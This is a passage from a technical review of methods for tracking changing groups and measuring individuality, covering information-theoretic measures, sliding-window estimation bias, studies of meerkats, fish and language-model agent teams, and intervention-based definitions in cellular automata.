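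Methods that assigned members to groups accurately did not always detect events accurately. The tests of event detection compared Louvain and Infomap. Louvain detected too many new groups early in the record and too many partial mergers throughout. Infomap was accurate on new groups but detected too many mergers early on. Both were accurate on dissolved groups. Brisson and colleagues compared the number of detected events with the true number, so a missed merger and a false one could cancel out. The actual errors may therefore be larger than these results suggest.

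*A model for generating temporal networks with dynamic community structure* (Zhong, Mondragón and Clegg, 2025) describes a generator that lets the user control how fast groups change by setting how similar they should be from one step to the next. A search procedure then adds or removes units and splits or merges groups until it reaches that similarity, and the generator fills each step with time-stamped contacts.

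Zhong and colleagues used it to test three methods that follow groups through time: GenLouvain, which maximises multislice modularity; NFC, which uses random walks; and CLAN, which spreads labels between neighbouring units. Their networks had 500 units at each of ten steps. GenLouvain and NFC recovered the groups very accurately when the groups changed slowly. Accuracy fell when the groups changed faster, when more contacts crossed between groups, and when more units joined or left the network. This turnover affected NFC most. CLAN did worse than the other two in almost every setting.

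They also used the generator to look for long-term memory in real networks. Each step in the generator depends only on the one before, as in most dynamic block models. When they matched it to citations among physics papers and to links between Reddit forums, it reproduced the similarity between groups at distant times. For emails at a research institution, it reproduced the short-term similarity but somewhat underestimated the long-term. Some email groups apparently last longer, or re-form more often, than a model without long-term memory would predict.

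In both sets of tests, the planted groups change only between steps, and the methods receive snapshots that match those steps. Neither set measures how much accuracy would fall if changes happened partway through a snapshot, as they would in a real record where groups change at times the analyst does not know.

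## Measuring individuality in a sliding window

Krakauer and colleagues propose testing whether a group carries information from its past into its future. The test requires a record of what each unit was doing at each moment, such as whether an AI agent was working or waiting. An analyst can repeat the test in a window that slides along the record, to look for when a group starts or stops carrying information forward. But the test needs much more data than a count of contacts does, and in short windows it can make unrelated units look like an individual.

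### Dividing the credit between a group and its environment

The theory divides the record into a system S, which is the candidate individual, and an environment E, which is everything else. It then asks how well their present states predict the system's next state, S′. Entropy, H, measures uncertainty in bits: a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has none. Mutual information, I, is how many bits knowing one variable tells about another. The total information that the system and its environment carry about the system's next state is:

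I(S, E; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | S, E)

The vertical bar means "given", so the last term is the uncertainty that remains once both present states are known.

The harder step is deciding how much of this total to credit to the system, because the system and its environment may carry the same information. A standard identity called the chain rule allows two divisions:

- Crediting the system first: I(S′; S) + I(S′; E | S)
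- Crediting the environment first: I(S′; E) + I(S′; S | E)

Krakauer and colleagues use three of these four terms to define kinds of individuality:

- Organismal individuality, A* = I(S′; S), is everything the system's present state predicts about its next one.
- Colonial individuality, A = I(S′; S | E), is what the system's present state adds once the environment's state is known.
- Environmentally determined individuality, nC = I(S′; E | S), is what the environment adds once the system's state is known.

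In this invented example, a team of AI agents is either working or waiting each minute, and its environment is a task queue that is either full or empty. In each row, the team and the queue together predict the team's next state perfectly, so the total is 1 bit.

| How the team chooses its next state | The queue | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates between working and waiting | Random | 1 | 1 | 0 |
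| Works if the queue was full, waits if it was empty | Random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Switches if the queue was full, carries on if it was empty | Random | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Alternates between working and waiting | Alternates in step with the team | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The team behaves identically in the top and bottom rows, but its colonial individuality drops from 1 bit to zero because the queue now carries the same information. A team that worked without a break would score zero on all three measures, since there would be no uncertainty about its next state to remove.

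Krakauer and colleagues explain these differences by dividing the total further, into information that is unique to the system, unique to the environment, shared by both, or complementary, meaning available only from the two together. A* is the system's unique information plus the shared information, while A is the system's unique information plus the complementary information. Researchers still disagree about how to calculate these four parts, but the values of A*, A and nC are the same whichever method is used.

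The names come from biology. An organism has absorbed much information about its surroundings through adaptation or learning, so it and its environment share much of the information that predicts its future. Microbes share less information with their surroundings and regulate themselves by continually interacting with them, as the team in the third row does with its queue. The environmentally determined kind, which includes a vortex that a temperature gradient maintains in a fluid, fits awkwardly in the list. In their 2014 version, Krakauer and colleagues treated a high nC as a sign that the analyst had chosen the wrong unit, because explaining the system then requires everything outside it.

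They also simulated a system and an environment, each with two possible states. When the environment was random and the two did not act in combination, organismal and colonial individuality were indistinguishable. As the combined effect grew stronger, colonial individuality replaced organismal individuality unless the system also had a strong memory of its own state. When the environment had a memory too, a system that followed it closely, in effect internalizing its pattern, scored high on A* and low on the other two measures.

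### Why larger candidates score higher

Adding a unit to the system can never lower A* or A, because a larger set of variables carries at least as much information as a smaller one. The scores therefore cannot locate a boundary by themselves. Suppose two agents are independent, and each repeats its previous state 90% of the time. Each has an A* of 0.53 bits, and the pair has an A* of 1.06 bits, so by this measure the pair is more of an individual than either agent.

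In the 2014 version, Krakauer and colleagues suggested enlarging the system one variable at a time until its predictions stopped improving. This procedure would fail with these two agents, because adding any agent with a habit improves the total. In the 2020 version, they say that a precise boundary would require a penalty for size, and leave the search for an optimal algorithm to future work. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* uses a stricter rule, under which an individual must predict itself better than any of its parts does, and any addition must make the prediction worse.

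That rule needs a score that can fall, such as the share of the group's uncertainty that its own past removes. The share is 53% for each agent and 53% for the pair, so joining them doesn't raise the score. But adding an unrelated agent whose behavior is more predictable would still raise it. A safer check is to subtract what the members predict separately from what they predict together, which gives exactly zero for two unrelated agents.

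There are also too many candidates to test them all. As *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out, there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to split n variables into a system and an environment. Ten agents give 1,022 candidates, and twenty give more than a million. If an analyst tested all 1,022 at the usual 5% level, about 51 would pass by chance even if none were individuals. This is a practical reason to look for groups first and test only those.

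### Sliding the window

Krakauer and colleagues define their measures for a process whose probabilities are known. To estimate them from a record in which groups come and go, an analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Choose a candidate group, and describe what each member was doing at each step with a small number of states, such as working or waiting.
2. Choose a time lag, which is how far ahead the group's present state should predict its future.
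3. Choose a window length, and count how often each present state of the group leads to each later state within the window.
4. Convert the counts into probabilities and calculate A*, A or another score.
5. Move the window along by one stride and repeat.
6. Calculate the same score on shuffled data, and keep only the windows in which the real score is clearly higher.

The lag should match how quickly members respond to one another. A team whose members take ten minutes to answer will look disconnected at a lag of one minute. Krakauer and colleagues call the choice of time scale "instrumentally critical", because regularities may be invisible over very short or very long intervals.

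The right way to shuffle depends on the question. Putting the steps in random order removes all dependence between them, so a higher score on the real data shows only that something in the group depends on its past. To test whether the members belong together, the analyst can shift each member's record in time by a different amount. This preserves each member's own pattern over time but breaks the alignment between members.

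It also helps to choose the candidate group using data other than the data used to test it, as Sekara and colleagues did with their student groups. If an analyst picks the group that looks most coordinated in a window and then tests it in the same window, a high score is partly a result of the selection.

### When the group changes inside the window

Pooling the steps in a window assumes that behaviour stays the same throughout it. *Modes of information flow in collective cohesion* (Sattari, Basak and colleagues, 2021) defines measures of this kind for stationary processes, whose statistics do not change over time. The assumption fails while a group is forming or dissolving, which is the period of interest.

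The estimate can be too high as well as too low. Suppose an agent has no memory but is working 90% of the time in the first half of a window and 10% of the time in the second. Within each half, its present state gives no information about its next one. Estimated across the whole window, however, its present state gives 0.32 bits, because a working agent is probably still in the first half and so will probably be working at the next step. Two agents that never interact but whose workloads fall at the same moment would also appear to share 0.32 bits, so a change of shift can look like the formation of an individual.

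Pooling the samples in a window can also hide a real connection. If one agent copies another perfectly for half the window and ignores it for the other half, the two halves average 0.5 bits, but the pooled estimate is 0.19 bits. If it copies the other agent in one half and does the opposite in the other, the pooled estimate is zero. Shorter windows reduce all of these errors but contain fewer samples.

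### The cost of short windows

Mutual information calculated directly from counts tends to be too high. When two variables are unrelated, the true value is zero and the estimate cannot be negative, so chance coincidences can only push it up. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) gives a proof of the size of the error when samples are plentiful. In bits, it is approximately:

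overestimate = (a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2)

Here a and b are the numbers of states the two variables can take, and N is the number of samples. For A*, both variables are states of the whole group, and the number of states of a group of yes-or-no units doubles with each unit added.

| Yes-or-no units | Joint states | Overestimate at N = 100 (bits) | Overestimate at N = 1,000 (bits) | Samples needed to reduce it to 0.1 bits |
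|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.006 | 65 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 353 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.6 | 0.16 | 1,623 |
| 5 | 32 | 6.9 | 0.69 | 6,932 |

At one sample a minute, a pair needs about an hour of data, a group of four needs 27 hours, and ten agents would need about 14 years. The log of twelve messages has only eleven steps from one minute to the next, so by the formula, the overestimate for even a single pair is about 0.6 bits, out of a possible 2.

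The figure of 6.9 bits is impossible, because five yes-or-no units can carry at most 5 bits. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) explains that corrections of this kind are valid only when every possible response occurs many times. With five independent units that are each on half the time, 100 samples would give an estimate of about 3 bits. Subtracting the formula's 6.9 would leave about −4 bits, although the true value is zero.

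*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) reports the same failure in measurements of neural networks. The correction averaged 0.114 bits when samples were plentiful, less than the variation between repeated runs. When samples were scarce, it averaged 3.739 bits and produced impossible values, as low as −3.169. More elaborate corrections also failed with scarce samples, but they didn't produce impossible values that would have alerted the analyst.

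Shuffled data are a better guide because they contain the same number of samples and states and so have much the same bias. Subtracting the average shuffled score removes most of the overestimate, but not the random variation between windows, which can still hide a weak connection.

These errors affect which individuals an analyst can find. Without a correction, large candidates score highest only because they have more states. Comparing scores properly against shuffled data corrects this, but it makes large, short-lived groups almost impossible to detect. The method is therefore more likely to detect individuals that are small, long-lived or quick to change state. For example, a four-agent team that exists for an hour might be perfectly cohesive but provide too few samples to confirm it.

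Sampling more often helps only if the agents' states change that fast. Recording a team every second instead of every minute gives 3,600 samples an hour, but if the agents change what they are doing about once a minute, most of those samples are repeats. A better remedy is to describe the group more simply. If the analyst records only how many of the four agents are working, the group has five states instead of 16, and the overestimate at 100 samples falls from 1.6 bits to about 0.12. However, the analyst can no longer tell which agents are working.

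### Meerkats in windows of 5 to 40 seconds

Richardson, Perony and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamical coupling during collective animal motion*, used sliding windows to find out when one wild meerkat influenced another. They attached GPS tags to the dominant male and female in a foraging group and recorded their positions every second for about 2 hours and 40 minutes. They did this six times, in five groups of 9 to 14 animals.

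For each pair, they measured how much one animal's movement revealed about the other's later movement, beyond what the other's own movement revealed. This quantity is nC, with one animal as the system and its partner as the environment. A high value means a boundary around a single animal leaves out something that helps determine its behaviour.

They tried windows of 5 to 40 seconds and chose 15, because wider windows blurred the decline in influence as the delay between the two movements grew. The window advanced by one second at a time, and they averaged the results over delays of up to 60 seconds. They then compared the flow of information in each direction:

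directionality = (flow from A to B − flow from B to A) / (flow from A to B + flow from B to A)

The significance test for these values used 100 artificial pairs of tracks for each real pair. Each artificial track reproduced the rhythm of a real animal's movements but had no connection to its partner's track. A meerkat tends to dig in one place for a while and then move on, so two unconnected animals will often be still at the same time. Simply shuffling the tracks would have destroyed this rhythm and made such long coincidences rare, so the real ones would have wrongly looked like evidence of influence.

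Influence came and went, and its direction changed. An animal strongly influenced its partner when it was 15 to 20 metres ahead, but the roles reversed if it got any further ahead. Animals at the rear could also influence those in front. Movements more than about 15 seconds old had no detectable effect.

The amount of influence they detected depended on the window. These figures are for the distance each animal moved per second:

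| Window length (seconds) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps with significant influence | 4.6% | 7.9% | 13.1% | 19.5% |

With a 5% significance level, chance alone would produce the result for five-second windows. The share then more than quadruples as the windows lengthen, although the animals' behaviour is the same, because longer windows contain more data and weaker influences become detectable. Richardson and colleagues reduced the bias by comparing distances between neighbouring data points instead of counting states, but a 15-second window still holds only 15 samples.

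The study resolves change over time, but only for pairs, and an untagged meerkat or an alarm call could have influenced both animals. Sattari and colleagues identify a further problem using simulated particles. The measure combines information from one animal alone with information that depends on the states of both. In the queue example, nC is 1 bit both when the queue alone determines what the team does and when the queue's effect depends on what the team was already doing.

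### Schools of two to five fish

Research on fish offers a way to measure change over time without estimating new probabilities in each short window. *Informative and misinformative interactions in a school of fish* (2017) tracks five fish through U-turns, with a value for each of the 20 ordered pairs every 0.02 seconds. The method estimates probabilities from pooled data, then calculates whether one fish's movement made the other's actual next movement more or less predictable at each moment. A negative value means that the first fish's movement was misleading about the second's. An average over a window can hide such moments because average information cannot be negative. The method still assumes that the fish follow the same rules throughout the pooled data.

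*Finding Continuity and Discontinuity in Fish Schools via Integrated Information Theory* (Niizato, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2018) used Φ to study whether a school holds together as a whole. Other researchers had developed this measure as part of a theory of consciousness. Φ is roughly the information lost when the analyst cuts a system in two where the cut loses the least. If two halves do not affect each other, cutting between them loses nothing and Φ is zero, so a group does not get a higher Φ merely by containing several separate habits.

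Niizato and colleagues filmed schools of two to five young ayu, a Japanese river fish, for 10 to 15 minutes in a shallow tank three metres square. At each time step, usually 0.05 seconds, they classed a fish as "on" if another fish was close enough, another fish was within its field of view, and the fish itself was turning fast enough. They calculated Φ for many thresholds.

On average, Φ rose with school size. In schools of two or three fish, it depended only on the distance threshold. In schools of four or five, it also depended on the field of view, which the researchers interpret as the appearance of leadership. Neither mutual information nor Boids, a standard computer model of flocking, showed this change between three and four fish.

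The break moved to between two and three fish when "on" instead meant being near the centre of the school and swimming in roughly the average direction. The study is therefore good evidence that the size of a school affects how it holds together, but weaker evidence that four is special. It also assumes that every fish can affect every other. Exact calculations of Φ are practical for only about seven or eight units.

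A ten-minute recording at this time step contains 12,000 samples. For five fish, the overestimate in simple mutual information would be only about 0.06 bits if the samples were independent, but samples 0.05 seconds apart are not. The long recording makes the estimate possible, but it also means each school has a single set of estimated rules. Niizato and colleagues plot Φ over time, and it drops when a leader emerges, but these drops reflect the school moving between states under the same rules. They would not reveal a change in how the fish respond to one another. A later study, *Four-Types of IIT-Induced Group Integrity of Plecoglossus altivelis*, distinguishes leadership in schools of four from "chasing" in pairs, where a narrow field of view matters most.

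Individuality can also change as a group develops. *Community First Theory* applies a measure from Krakauer and colleagues' theory to communities of *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism. Early on, 97% of cells were strongly coupled to their siblings. By the middle phase, when the community had eight cells, 27% had become largely self-determined by the study's criterion, and some coupling returned before the next division. The analysis divides the record into phases of development, which act as very wide windows, so it can show that individuality rises and falls but not exactly when.

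### Teams of language models

Riedl applied similar methods to the number-guessing teams of ten agents. The main experiments used 200 teams of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions: plain instructions, instructions with a persona for each agent, and personas plus a request to think about what the others might do. Success rates did not differ significantly between conditions.

One test compares the whole team with its members. V is the team's error in a round, X_k is agent k's guess relative to an equal share of the target, and V′ is the error in the next round:

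score = I(V; V′) − sum of I(X_k; V′) over all ten agents

A positive score means that the team's error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions do, even when added together. The test is conservative when several agents carry the same information, because the score subtracts that information several times and can be negative even when the team is coordinated.

Another test checks pairs of agents for synergy, which is information about their next guesses that is available only from their present guesses taken together. A third measures how well sets of three agents predict the team's error. Riedl reduced every variable to two levels, high and low, to limit the number of states.

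The evidence is stronger for the teams as a population than for any particular team. On the whole-team test, only about 3.5% of teams were significant at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance. The population-level evidence comes from combining all the teams' results and from comparing scores with shuffled data. In that comparison, the typical score was above zero in all three conditions. On the pair test, about 32% of teams passed individually: 37% with plain instructions, 44% with personas, and 18% with the request to think about others.

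That request was nevertheless the only condition in which sets of three agents predicted the team's next error better than shuffled data did. Adding a third agent barely improved on the best pair's prediction, so the coordination seems to consist of agents aligning with the shared feedback, not of complex combinations. These results support calling such teams coordinated, but they leave open whether each team is a single individual.

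Riedl warns that estimates from short records tend to be too high and can produce false positives, especially with more levels or larger sets of agents. With ten rounds, and so nine transitions, the simple formula overestimates the total information behind the pair test by about 0.7 bits, out of a possible 2. *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* confirms in simulations that estimates of this total are too high when there are few samples. For the whole-team test, the formula implies that the score is too low, because the score subtracts ten overestimates from one. Both tests need the comparison with shuffled data.

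Some of Riedl's results changed under different corrections and tests. With three levels instead of two, the condition that asked agents to think about others failed the pair test when Riedl removed a straight-line trend from the guesses (p = 0.991). When Riedl instead compared the teams with simulated agents that halved the remaining range, it was the only condition to pass (p = 0.025). Using more levels can also produce spurious synergy. *Bias in O-Information Estimation* shows, for a related measure, that three independent variables with K levels each look strongly synergistic when the number of samples is between about K² and K³, which is 9 to 27 samples for three levels.

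Riedl's main text and appendix seem to describe different shuffles. The main text describes shifting agents' records in time to break the alignment between them. The appendix describes moving blocks of rounds for all agents together, which would keep them aligned within each round. A high score against the second shuffle is evidence that the order of rounds matters, but weaker evidence that the agents depend on one another.

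Successful teams also left shorter records, because they stopped as soon as they found the number. About 23% finished before round ten. When Riedl used only the first 15 rounds, the whole-team result remained significant overall. With the first ten, it was significant only for teams whose agents thought about one another (p = 0.028).

Riedl's measures give one value per game, so they cannot show when a team became coordinated. A sliding window of five rounds would contain only four transitions, too few to estimate the information in even a single pair. Repeating the game many times and pooling round 5 across teams would provide enough samples, but it would describe the typical team at round 5, not the history of any one team. Even then, information from the past would show only that the agents' behaviour is predictable from one another's. Showing that they affect one another requires an intervention,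 such as replacing one agent's guess.

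## Following an individual whose parts and boundary change

An analyst who estimates Krakauer and colleagues' measures in a sliding window must keep the group's membership fixed within each window. Matching groups by overlap allows members to change but gives no evidence that the group holds together. Three more recent methods make changes of membership part of the definition of an individual. One works from a record of what each unit did. The other two need much more, either the probabilities of whole histories or the ability to alter part of the system and run it again.

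### Labels that move between inside, boundary and outside

A Markov blanket is a set of boundary variables that, once known, make the inside and outside of a system statistically independent. A cell membrane is the usual example, because the surroundings affect the cell's interior only through it. Beck and Ramstead's *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) gives every element a label (environment, boundary or interior) that can change at each time step. Researchers have often assumed instead that a boundary always consists of the same elements, which rules out a flame because it keeps moving into new fuel.

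In their model, a few summary variables describe each of the three parts. Write s for the environment, b for the boundary and z for the interior. The next value of each then depends on:

- next s: s and b
- next b: s, b and z
- next z: b and z

The environment and the interior therefore never influence each other directly. Similarly, an element's label cannot change directly from "environment" to "interior", so an agent joining a team would first have to spend some time in the team's boundary.

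These rules still allow far too many boundaries, because every single element has a Markov blanket at every moment. Beck and Ramstead choose among them by looking for the labels that give the simplest description of the whole system. The analyst supplies a series of measurements for every element, such as its temperature or position, and sets the number of summary variables and the largest number of objects to look for. The procedure is then:

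1. Estimate each element's label at each time, according to which part's summary variables best explain its measurements.
2. Estimate the summary variables again, using those labels.
3. Adjust the rules by which the summary variables and labels change, keeping the forbidden influences at zero.
4. Repeat for 50 rounds, start afresh at least ten times, and keep the run with the best score, which rewards a close fit and penalises complexity.

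One of the four test systems was a burning fuse, with fuel, oxidiser and temperature measured at 200 points. The best run labelled the flame as the object, the front and back of the burning zone as its boundary, and the burned and unburned parts of the fuse as environment. The labels followed the flame along the fuse, and the object disappeared when the flame went out. Some other runs labelled the burned section as the object, but they scored lower.

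Two solutions were common for Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that pass momentum along when they collide. In the more common one, the object was whichever balls were swinging, on either side, and the environment was the balls at rest. In the other, the balls at rest were the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. An older method with fixed labels always found one object centred on the middle ball, no matter how many balls were swinging.

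The labels are less suitable for counting individuals than these results suggest. In the more common solution for the cradle, the algorithm treats the swinging balls on the left and those on the right as the same object, although they are different balls. A simulated cell made of particles had the opposite problem. Beck and Ramstead allowed for up to 11 objects, and the algorithm used five: disordered particles, a simple membrane, a membrane with rotating arms, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. A reader would probably count one cell with two parts. The membrane's label changed when it grew arms. Similarly, a team that changed how it worked might seem to dissolve and be replaced by another.

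The remaining test used the Lorenz attractor, in which a single point circles one centre for a while and then switches to the other. The algorithm labelled the point "object" near one centre and "environment" near the other. Since this point was the only thing observed, there were no separate parts to group, and the label describes a phase of its behaviour.

The version they tested also assumes that the summary variables change linearly and that the labels change independently of them. Beck and Ramstead say this version divides systems sensibly but is unreliable for prediction. Without new measurements, the labels soon drift towards equal probability.

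### One set of data, several boundaries

Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, adapts the method to product design, where the boundary is the surface of a cup. The adapted algorithm has to fit the data while also meeting requirements, such as a target temperature for the outer surface. The data come from simulated cups, each with 30 points along its height. Changing the requirements while leaving the data alone moved the boundary a long way:

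| Simulated data | Requirements compared | Points in the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Double-walled cup | Espresso cup or travel mug | 3 or 21 |
| Single-walled tea cup | Outer temperature of about 76°C or 80°C | 2 or 11 |
| Nearly identical readings at every point | Espresso cup or travel mug | 6 or 3 |

In the last case, nothing in the data favored one boundary over another, yet all five runs with the same requirements agreed. Agreement between repeated runs is therefore weak evidence that a boundary is in the data. A better check is to leave out the requirements and compare the scores of the best and second-best divisions. If the scores are nearly equal, the data do not determine where the boundary is.

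Beck and Ramstead's original method has no such requirements, but an analyst still chooses the number of objects and summary variables, and those choices could matter just as much when the data are weak. Possati also notes that the search is guaranteed to reach only a local optimum, a solution that small adjustments cannot improve. The demonstration labels each point based on its average over time, so it does not test how well labels follow a moving boundary.

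### Patterns whose parts make one another more probable

*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) treats an individual as a pattern that extends through time as well as space. A pattern specifies the values of some variables at some times and leaves everything else open, as in "A is working at minute 1 and B is working at minute 2". A pattern can include different units at different times, so a change of members needs no special treatment.

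Biehl's main example is the glider in the Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells that all follow one simple rule. A glider is a small shape that travels diagonally across the grid, and after several steps it occupies none of its original cells. It also exists in only some histories of the grid. Biehl therefore prefers patterns to sets of cells, which exist in every history whether or not a glider passes through them.

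Most patterns are arbitrary, such as half a glider together with a distant block. Biehl's criterion is that every part of an individual should make the rest of it more probable. A monkey's leg makes the rest of a monkey much more probable but has little effect on the probability of a tree trunk. For a pattern x, the score is:

ι(x) = the smallest value of log₂ [p(x) / (p(x₁) × p(x₂) × …)] over all ways of cutting x into parts x₁, x₂, …

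The pattern is an entity, Biehl's term for a candidate individual, if ι is above zero.

Suppose ten agents in a ring pass a single task around. Each is equally likely to have it at the start, and each minute the holder passes it to the next agent with probability 0.9 and otherwise keeps it. The pattern in which A has the task at minute 1, B at minute 2 and C at minute 3 has probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081. Separating the first minute from the other two gives parts with probabilities 0.1 and 0.09, and 0.081 is nine times their product. No other cut gives a smaller ratio, so ι is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. The pattern is therefore an entity, even though no agent appears in it twice. If we add what an unrelated agent was doing at minute 2, the cut between that agent and the rest gives a ratio of exactly 1, so the larger pattern is not an entity.

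This criterion replaces the usual question about identity over time. Four-dimensionalism is the philosophical view that objects have parts in time just as they have parts in space. On this view, Tuesday's team is the same as Monday's if both belong to one pattern. This removes the need to match groups step by step, which is hardest when two gliders collide and one emerges.

However, many overlapping patterns can meet the criterion at once. Biehl analyzed a system of two independent units that never change state, observed at three times. A reader would count two individuals, but the criterion gives eight. For each unit, the full history and every pair of times qualify, including the first and third without the second. By the same calculation, one unchanging unit observed at twelve times would give 4,083 entities. To get a sensible count, an analyst would need another rule, such as keeping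 only entities that no larger entity contains.

Other criteria could use the same kind of pattern. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (2017) defines actions and perceptions for any chosen set of patterns. It mentions organisational closure, roughly the idea that a system's processes sustain one another, as an alternative way to choose the patterns.

The amount of computation required is a more serious obstacle. Even two units at three times give six variables, which can be divided in 203 ways, and the number of divisions grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables. The calculation also needs the probability of every possible history. For a seven-by-seven Game of Life grid over three steps, a simple table of these probabilities would take up about 7 × 10²⁹ petabytes. Biehl gives 5 × 10³⁰, which appears to count bits as bytes. A table for the twelve-message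 log, with one yes-or-no variable per agent per minute, would take up about 19 million petabytes. A compact model of the agents' behaviour could replace the table, but the analyst would still have an enormous number of divisions to check.

### Finding where a disturbance goes

*Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) identifies individuals by changing part of a system and looking for the effects later. The theory concerns cellular automata, grids like the Game of Life where every cell follows a fixed rule. Doubrovinski proposed the approach and directed the work, and Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, formulated the definitions and proved the results.

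The test starts with a region of the grid at one moment. In principle, the experimenter replaces its contents with each possible alternative in turn, leaves everything outside it alone, and runs the system forward. A later region is a descendant of the first if it meets four conditions:

- Recovery: for at least three-quarters of the alternatives, the later contents reveal which one the experimenter used, with at most k bits missing.
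- Tracking: a program of at most k bits can locate the later region from what is known about the original one and its surroundings.
- Connection: the cells of the later region form a single connected piece.
- Economy: the region is close to the smallest one that meets the other conditions.

The economy condition rules out a region that would qualify just by being large enough to cover everything the disturbance could reach. Tracking prevents an analyst from picking cells from all over the grid until they happen to contain enough information.

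A lineage is a chain of regions, one for each time step. The contents of consecutive regions must determine each other to within k bits, and a disturbance to any region must be recoverable from every later one. The second condition excludes an empty region drifting through empty space, which would meet the first because its contents hardly change.

The number of bits here is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce one thing given another. No general procedure can calculate it, but Doubrovinski proves that simple counting gives almost the same answer for the recovery condition. For example, if sixteen alternatives all lead to the same later contents, four bits are missing.

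### Why two exact copies count as two

Two identical objects can't be told apart by their contents, but Doubrovinski counts them as two if they are causally separate, meaning that a disturbance to one never reaches the other.

A record of what happened is not enough to establish this. Doubrovinski constructs two systems with identical histories, each containing the same two copies. In one, nothing can move. In the other, each cell has an extra slot, and the contents of every slot shift one cell to the right at each step. The slots all start empty, so nothing visibly changes. A disturbance to the left-hand copy would eventually reach the right-hand one in the second system but not in the first.

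To follow an individual, we also need to know how much information passes between regions, not only which regions can affect which others. In another pair of systems, a moving pattern has the same history and the same influences between regions, but one system carries any disturbance forward intact while the other reduces it to a single bit per cell.

Two lineages belong to the same individual at a particular moment if they occupy the same region, or if a disturbance to one can be recovered from the other then or later. This connection can be direct or run through other lineages. An individual splits when its lineages stop being connected, and individuals fuse when their separate lineages become connected. If one individual splits in two and the two later fuse, the family tree contains a loop. Doubrovinski counts these loops but says that finding a cellular automaton that provably has one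 is an open problem.

The words "or later" also make the count depend on the length of the record. If two lineages exchange their contents after an hour, a disturbance made before they meet may still pass from one to the other, so they can count as one individual from the start. For a fixed set of lineages, a longer record can merge individuals at earlier times but never separate them, much as a longer time window does with components.

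### A square that becomes four

The main theorem concerns the parity rule, under which a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of its four neighbours are 1, and 0 otherwise. A single 1 on an empty grid turns into four 1s, one in each neighbouring cell. After another step, there are again four 1s, each two cells from the position of the original 1.

Doubrovinski proves that something similar happens to a square of side q with any contents. Its information moves outwards in four square regions, one in each direction, at one cell per step. By time q at the latest, a disturbance to one region can no longer reach the others, so the square has become four individuals. From time q onwards, each region contains an exact copy of the original square whenever the time is a power of two.

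The theorem also shows why the definition of a descendant requires connection. The outer half of the region moving east and the outer half of the region moving west together have as many cells as the original square, a short program can locate them, and they reveal any disturbance to the original exactly. Doubrovinski calls such patchworks chimeras. Counting them would add individuals made from pieces of others. The connection condition excludes this one because there is a gap between its halves. If a path of extra cells joined the halves, the economy condition would exclude the chimera once the gap was long enough.

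The split into four holds for every threshold k from a fixed constant up to about q², the number of bits in the square. For a square of side 10, the range is nearly 100 bits, less some constants that Doubrovinski does not calculate. The length of this range, called the persistence of the split, measures the degree of individuality, from marginal for a split that appears at only a few thresholds to robust for one that holds across a wide range. For very small squares, subtracting the constants might leave no range at all.

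Raising k generally makes it easier for chains of regions to qualify as lineages, but also easier for lineages to count as separate. Doubrovinski therefore suggests using a separate threshold for each condition and measuring how much area a split covers in a plot of the two thresholds. This is similar to sweeping the window length and looking for groups that stay the same.

The theorem's count of four is for four particular lineages. It is still a conjecture that a search of every possible lineage would also find four individuals, although Doubrovinski proves that at large powers of two every descendant lies almost entirely in one of the four regions. In a computer check with a square of side 4, exactly four squares of that size contained all the original information at ten of the twelve times tested. At the other two, steps 12 and 20, sixteen squares did. An observer who looked only at one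 of those two steps might count sixteen individuals, most of which do not last.

### Why the parity rule has no preferred individuals

The theorem starts from a square the analyst chose. Doubrovinski defines autonomy to find out whether a system favours certain regions. A region is autonomous if a disturbance inside it reaches some later region in full, while disturbances to the cells just outside it leave at most k bits in that later region. This is a version of the Markov blanket that uses interventions instead of observations.

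Under the parity rule, the result depends only on the shapes of the regions, their relative positions and the time between them, not on their contents. The original square is therefore no more autonomous than an empty square of the same size. Once the analyst has chosen a square, it has four descendants, but nothing in the system singles out that square.

For a square of side 4, these are the numbers of bits that leak from the 16 cells touching it into the region moving east:

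| Time step | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits leaked | 2 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The region is therefore fully insulated from the square's neighbours only at certain moments. Autonomy can pick out particular regions only if the system has real boundaries. A membrane made of ordinary cell states does not work, because most disturbances would open it, and a permanent barrier written into the rule makes the answer trivial. Doubrovinski suggests that a self-repairing membrane might work, but has not yet built one.

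### A team that replaces every member

The earlier team of ten agents replaces one original member in every window. All three methods can count it as one individual throughout, but for different reasons.

With Beck and Ramstead's labels, the team can remain one object if its overall behaviour keeps following the same rules and newcomers pass through the boundary, even if nobody hands anything over. A new team that behaves just like the old one could receive the same label, as the balls on opposite sides of Newton's cradle do.

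Biehl's criterion requires statistical links between the parts of the team's history. The first and last versions of the team do not have to be linked directly, because the versions in between can connect them. The members also have to depend on one another, since ten agents with independent habits would count as ten separate patterns.

Doubrovinski's definition is much stricter. Suppose a team has ten agents with 10 bits of memory each, and in each window one agent is replaced and passes 9 of its bits to its replacement. The team loses only one of its 100 bits per window, so it changes little from one window to the next. But after ten replacements, 10 of the original bits are gone, and the team is a single lineage only if k is at least about 10. This condition may be too strict for teams that correct their own mistakes, because a team that completely undoes a disturbance also erases the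 evidence of it.

If the departed agents later regroup as a rival team, Doubrovinski treats the original team as having split in two, as with the ship of Theseus. Neither resulting team has a better claim to be the original.

### Which methods work on message logs

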